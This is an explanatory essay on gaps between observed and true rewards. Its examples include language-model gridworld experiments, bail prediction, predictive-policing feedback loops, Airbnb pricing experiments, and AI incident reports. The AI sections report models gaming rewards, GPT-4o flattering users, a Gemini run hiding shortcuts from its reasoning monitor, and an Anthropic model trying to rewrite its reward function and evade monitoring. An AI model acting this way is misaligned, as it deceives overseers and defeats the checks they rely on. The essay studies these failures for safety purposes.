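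Çağatan and Zhao call the gaps in the first two tasks reward hacking, but some of them may have arisen simply because the models were not told what the tasks were for. In the first task, all four models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so they were not taking advantage of the supervisor's absence and may just have taken the shortest route. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. It still did much worse than the Qwen model in the table, which had received no such instruction.

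A high hidden reward can be misleading too. In the interruption task, the Qwen model in the table scored well because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for something to collect. It did what the designers wanted, but there is no reason to expect the same behaviour in a task where the tile looks different.

The training experiments give clearer evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored poorly on both observed and hidden reward and showed no comparable gap between the two. In the boat race, the two larger models learned to move back and forth over a single rewarded tile. Their observed reward rose to about 22, but their hidden reward, which measures what the designers cared about, ended near zero. The untrained Qwen model that completed laps had a similar observed reward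 of 24 but a hidden reward of 48.

The models failed partly because they never saw the reward for a full lap. The training method compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones. The models found the back-and-forth trick immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had no laps to reinforce. In the shortcut task, similar failures were not fixed by more detailed feedback on individual steps, a longer memory, or a prompt that encouraged exploration. The prompt only made the model settle on the shortcut later.

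Training sometimes improved hidden reward. In the shortcut task, the largest model improved on both rewards, reaching about 40 on observed reward and 25 on hidden reward. In another task, where the two rewards were identical and the layout changed, training worked well for models of all sizes. Training can therefore help even when there is a gap between observed and true reward, but we cannot tell from the observed reward how much it helped.

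### How far the results carry over to systems in use

Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of potentially dangerous AI behaviour. They asked whether each experiment measured what it claimed to, whether it covered all of that behaviour, and whether the result would hold elsewhere. No study got their top rating on the last question. Only two of the studies were about reward hacking, the one by Denison and colleagues and a 2025 study of reasoning models. They judged the overall evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of probability but their term for evidence that points towards the risk and has serious limitations.

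Their search ended in August 2025, so it missed the newer work on self-grading and gridworlds. They also chose studies partly for how influential the studies were, and did not assess the experiments by Wen and colleagues or Williams and colleagues, though the same questions are useful for judging those.

The first concern is that researchers often build the loophole themselves. Everitt and colleagues placed the corrupt tile, and Africa and Ting let a model choose its own reward. Such experiments can show what happens when a system is trained with a loophole present, but not how often real tasks contain one. Wen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence here that ordinary training can make observed reward diverge from true reward, because they used a standard method, a common source of preferences and real raters.

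Model size is another concern. Among models of known size, the largest one trained in the language-model experiments had 27 billion parameters, and many commercial systems are much larger. A more capable model may understand better what its designers want, but it may also find more ways to score well without doing it. The grid tasks offer some support for both possibilities, since one large model completed the laps and another did not. Højmark and colleagues found that an OpenAI model became more sensitive to graders' preferences as training continued, which suggests that the problem does not simply disappear in stronger systems.

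The evidence on remedies is more encouraging. Asking about a separately chosen action reduced tampering from 18% to 6% of episodes in the apple task. Removing the model's control over its reward reduced grade inflation, and training on correctness made wrong answers less persuasive. But each remedy depended on accurate feedback that the experimenters already had, from a program with built-in knowledge of the task, a set of reference answers or a thorough collection of tests. Developers often turn to human approval because they have none of these.

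More realistic experiments would help, but they are hard to run. Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbot on real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Uuk and colleagues suspect that, for the most dangerous behaviours, no responsible experiment could be realistic enough to settle the question.

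## Field data and case reports

In field data, evidence that a reward is wrong or missing often exists by luck. For example, two judges may differ in leniency, or a health survey may happen to include a question about drugs.

### Bail decisions

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. Courts record whether released defendants come back, but a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a date. The judge's decision therefore determines whether the outcome is observed, as in the apple-tasting game.

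In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on several hundred thousand of these cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict missed court dates from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed a court date. This finding uses only observed outcomes. If judges had noticed reassuring signs in court that were not on file, they would have released the safer members of this group, yet most of those they released still missed court.

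Showing that the program would make better decisions overall is harder. Jailed defendants may have been riskier than released defendants with identical files, because judges see things that the files omit. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) avoids guessing about jailed defendants by using differences in leniency between judges. Its method, called contraction, starts with the most lenient judge's cases. From the defendants this judge released, it moves those the program rates riskiest to jail, until as many people are jailed as under a stricter judge.

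With invented numbers for 1,000 similar cases each, the comparison might look like this:

| Who decides | Released | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 150 |
| Program, starting from the lenient judge's releases | 800 | 120 |

The strict judge jails 100 more people than the lenient judge and prevents 30 missed court dates. The program also jails 100 more people than the lenient judge, but prevents 60. The court knows which of the 100 people the program chose missed their court dates, because the lenient judge released them all.

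Contraction works only if the judges face a similar mix of cases. In New York, the judge who heard a case was largely determined by who was on duty. Contraction also cannot evaluate a rule that would release defendants whom even the most lenient judge jailed. For those defendants, the worst-case bounds still apply.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that the extra defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than only from the next-riskiest. In a broader simulation, the program reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. These larger figures are less secure than the contraction results because the simulation estimates jailed defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. When they repeated the simulation with more pessimistic estimates,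 the gains shrank but did not disappear.

Judges may care about more than missed court dates, such as violent crime or whether a defendant would lose a job while in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other outcomes, including violent crime and the racial make-up of the jail population, and found that the program could improve on the judges' results there too. They could not check everything a judge might reasonably consider.

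The simulation also assumes that the program's recommendations take effect, but in practice a judge reads the risk score and then decides. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider such scores. The law changed how judges set bail, but it increased releases only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. A scoring program's simulated benefit is therefore a poor forecast of what a court will gain by adopting it.

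### Patrols that create their own records

Police records have a similar gap, because officers find more crime where they patrol more. If software uses these records to plan the next patrols, an area that police neglected in the past may continue to look safe.

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but arrests were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods. They then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, on the arrest records. It would have sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

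*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains the mechanism with a simple model. Suppose a department sends one patrol each night to area A or area B, with probabilities equal to each area's share of past recorded crimes. The records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, although a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either. A gets 60% of patrols on average and so produces 60% of new records. The expected split therefore stays at 60 to 40 instead of moving toward 50 to 50.

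A small real difference in crime between the areas makes the problem worse. If a patrol finds a crime 11% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B, A's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues propose a correction in which the department records a crime found in A with probability equal to B's current share of patrols, and a crime found in B with probability equal to A's share. New records then accumulate in the ratio 0.11 to 0.10, and A's share of patrols settles at 0.11/0.21, or about 52%. This is a form of inverse-probability weighting, so it needs some patrols in every area.

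The main objection is that PredPol said it did not use drug arrests. Its forecasts relied on crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues find that such reports weaken the loop but do not necessarily remove it. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated a forecasting system based on victim reports in Bogotá and found that it could miss areas where victims are less likely to report crimes.

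Some experimental evidence also favours the software. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) analysed a Los Angeles trial that randomly chose each day whether officers followed the algorithm's map or one drawn by human analysts. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two, which suggests that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, who worked from similar records. But the trial could not measure a feedback loop that builds up over months, because the maps changed daily and arrests from both kinds of day entered the same database.

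In a rare direct check of forecasts, Sankin and Mattu (2023), journalists at The Markup, compared more than 23,000 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported there. Fewer than one in 200 matched. A police captain told them that the department had hardly used the software, so the forecasts had little chance to change the outcomes by prompting patrols that deterred the predicted crimes.

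Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and a larger police supplier, SoundThinking, took over some of its technology. Predictive policing has not ended. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that use only a person's profile to predict whether they will offend, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places. In August 2025, the British government announced plans for a crime-forecasting map of England and Wales by 2030.

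### A chatbot that users liked too much

The bail and policing data have gaps, but OpenAI had plenty of feedback about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company misread that feedback.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Together, they produced a model that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

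Before launch, the new model did well on the usual automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small random group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease and launched the model.

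The company completed the release on Friday, April 25, and watched early usage over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented the mistake. The test measured whether users liked the answers, partly through the same thumbs ratings that training had rewarded. If users tended to approve of flattery, that would have raised both the training reward and the test result, so the test could not be an independent check. The expert testers could provide one because their opinions were not part of the training reward. Wen and colleagues could detect the same problem in their experiments because they knew the right answers, but OpenAI had no answer key.

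OpenAI blames the new reward only tentatively. It believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift. Its account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time and no figure for how much more the model flattered people. OpenAI has since said it will test for flattery before each launch and block a launch over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

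### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Google found a clearer example in one of its own small training runs, which did not contribute to any product. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to detect shortcuts, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to safety for a new model, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) accompanied the model's release.

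According to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of the finished solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If we treat those features as a count of shortcuts and set the starting number at 100, the figures imply the following:

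| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of shortcuts rose by about a quarter and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, while the count of suspicious words fell by 61%. A developer who relied on that count would have wrongly concluded that training was reducing the problem.

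Google could detect shortcuts that the model didn't mention because it could inspect the solutions as well as the reasoning. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The 26% rise is weaker evidence of how the penalty affected the number of shortcuts, because shortcuts often become more common during training anyway. The result also comes from one small run.

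Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against the tampering detector in the apple-collecting experiment, and the detector became less reliable in the same way. Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors for this reason.

Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that a model in training was adding comments for a "reviewer" even in tasks that had no reviewer. The model had also learned that piling up warnings and qualifications raised a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment.

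In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and checked every environment. More than 10% had faults. The company then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that had allowed shortcuts. In simulations, this model tried to rewrite its own reward function and evade monitoring, which the company's production models did not do in the same tests.

### Airbnb listings that compete for guests

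Other people's reactions are hard to detect in an ordinary A/B test because every number in it may be accurate. Suppose two similar flats on a rental site each get ten bookings a month, and the site raises its fee on one of them. Two guests who would have booked that flat leave the site and a third books the other flat, so the monthly totals are 7 and 11. The experiment measures a loss of 4 bookings from the higher fee. If the site raised the fee on both flats, the third guest would have no reason to switch, and each flat would lose only 2.

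The test therefore measures a deviation, not the effect of raising every fee. Economists call the difference interference bias.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured this bias on Airbnb by running two kinds of experiment at once. They grouped similar listings into clusters, using records of which listings people viewed in the same search session. In a random 25% of the clusters, they assigned each listing separately to a higher or lower guest fee. In the other 75%, they assigned whole clusters, so that most close competitors had the same fee policy. The fee changes applied only to listings from long-standing hosts.

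In the test that randomised single listings, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.207 per listing. An estimated 32.6% of this loss was due to interference, which leaves about 0.14. The journal version, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025), gives a lower estimate of interference, about a fifth. Both estimates of interference are minimums, because guests can still switch between clusters. A company that relied on the single-listing test would have overestimated the harm from a fee increase and might have rejected a profitable one.

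A second experiment tested a new algorithm for suggesting prices to hosts. When the algorithm was assigned to individual listings, bookings fell by 0.106 per listing. When it was assigned to whole clusters of listings, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant. Interference caused an estimated 54% of the apparent effect, but the difference between the designs could have been due to chance. Many hosts ignore price suggestions, so the experiment would have had to be much larger to detect even a substantial bias.

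### Testing a policy instead of an action

Several experimental designs vary the policy itself, and each captures a different kind of reaction.

| Unit that changes policy | Reaction the design captures | Reaction it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One listing or page view | Almost none | Competition and changes of habit |
| A cluster of similar listings, or a region | Competition within the cluster | Competition between clusters |
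| The whole market for a period (switchback) | Competition throughout the market | Habits that take longer than a period to change |
| The same users for months or years (long-term holdout) | Changes in those users' habits | Competition between them and other users |

Clustering reduces bias but makes estimates less precise, because results for listings in the same cluster tend to be correlated. If each cluster contains n listings whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance is about 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as with independent listings. With 100 listings per cluster and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 5.95, so the standard error is 2.4 times as large. In simulations based on Airbnb data, *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) found that clustering removed up to 62% of the bias but made the estimates much noisier.

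A switchback experiment doesn't require deciding which listings compete. A delivery company might toss a coin each hour to decide whether every courier in a city gets a bonus, so couriers never compete with others on different terms. However, couriers who came out for the bonus may still be working in the next hour. If that hour has no bonus, it will look better than it would if the company never paid bonuses. The company can use longer periods and discard the data from the start of each, as in the block method of Arora and colleagues.

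Switching the bonus on and off every hour cannot show how many couriers would sign up, or give up other work, if the bonus became permanent. Couriers in the experiment learn that they get it about half the time and plan around that. The test of careful and aggressive driverless cars had the same flaw.

Long experiments on the same people can measure slow reactions. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an internet radio service. Pandora randomly divided the listeners into nine groups, played each group a different amount of advertising and kept the groups unchanged for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising as a one-month experiment would have suggested.

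Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, separated the immediate effect of Google's advertisements from the change in users' habits. They compared people who saw a changed set of advertisements every day with people newly selected each day to see it. Both groups saw the same kind of advertisements on any given day, so a difference in how often they clicked reflected what the first group had learned from past exposure. People who had seen many poor advertisements became less likely to click on any. Google used these results to justify halving the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

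In a permanent randomised holdout, a company keeps a small random group on the old policy after everyone else moves to the new one. The comparison can continue as long as the policy is in use and can reveal effects that nobody expected at launch. But users in the holdout still share a market with everyone else. If the new policy drives good sellers off the site, both groups lose them and the comparison shows no difference. A company can hold out a whole region to measure such effects, though it then has few regions to compare.

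Another method randomises buyers and sellers at the same time. According to Columbia Business School, Li and other researchers used this design in marketplace simulations to measure competition on both sides and correct the estimated effect for it.

An ordinary experiment is sometimes accurate enough, but on a platform that matches customers with providers, this can depend on the matching rule. *Pricing Experiments in Matching Marketplaces under Interference* (Delarue and Karakolios, 2025) analyses an estimator for such platforms that accounts for how scarce supply is. If the platform ignores differences in revenue when it makes matches, the estimator is unbiased as long as the effect of the price change is small compared with total demand, which is often the case. If the platform takes revenue into account, the estimator is unbiased only when there is little or no interference. An engineer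 who changes the matching rule could therefore make the company's price experiments misleading without changing the experiments.

### Which cases become public

We know the true reward in few of these cases. Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and the Oakland comparison relies on a survey about drug use, although police also arrest people for selling drugs. Even the cluster experiment at Airbnb only reduces the bias in the estimate. In most field data, we can show that an observed reward was wrong, and often in which direction, but not by exactly how much.

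Published failures are also an unrepresentative sample. The flattery in one version of GPT-4o became obvious within a weekend, but a model that grew slightly more flattering with each update might never have prompted a rollback or a public explanation. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its detailed account covers one. The others may have been fine or may have had faults that OpenAI's tests could not detect. But companies rarely publish a report when an A/B test gives the right answer, so known failures can also make observed reward look less reliable than it is.

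Companies decide what to disclose as well. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that Google's safety report compares the new model with different older models on different measures, so that the new one always comes out ahead, and gives the measure of flattery as the clearest example. Holtz and colleagues multiplied their booking figures by an undisclosed constant to protect Airbnb's data. This leaves the percentage due to interference unchanged, but outsiders cannot tell how many bookings that percentage represents.

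Admissions of error are more credible than favourable comparisons, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. We can be fairly confident that the incidents at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic happened, but we cannot use them to estimate how common such incidents are. Anthropic's review is the most useful for estimating frequency, because the company checked all its training environments, not just those that had caused trouble. Its figure of more than 10% covers configuration errors as well as exploitable rewards, and it describes one company during unusually fast growth. The figure may also be too low, since Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some real warnings as false alarms.
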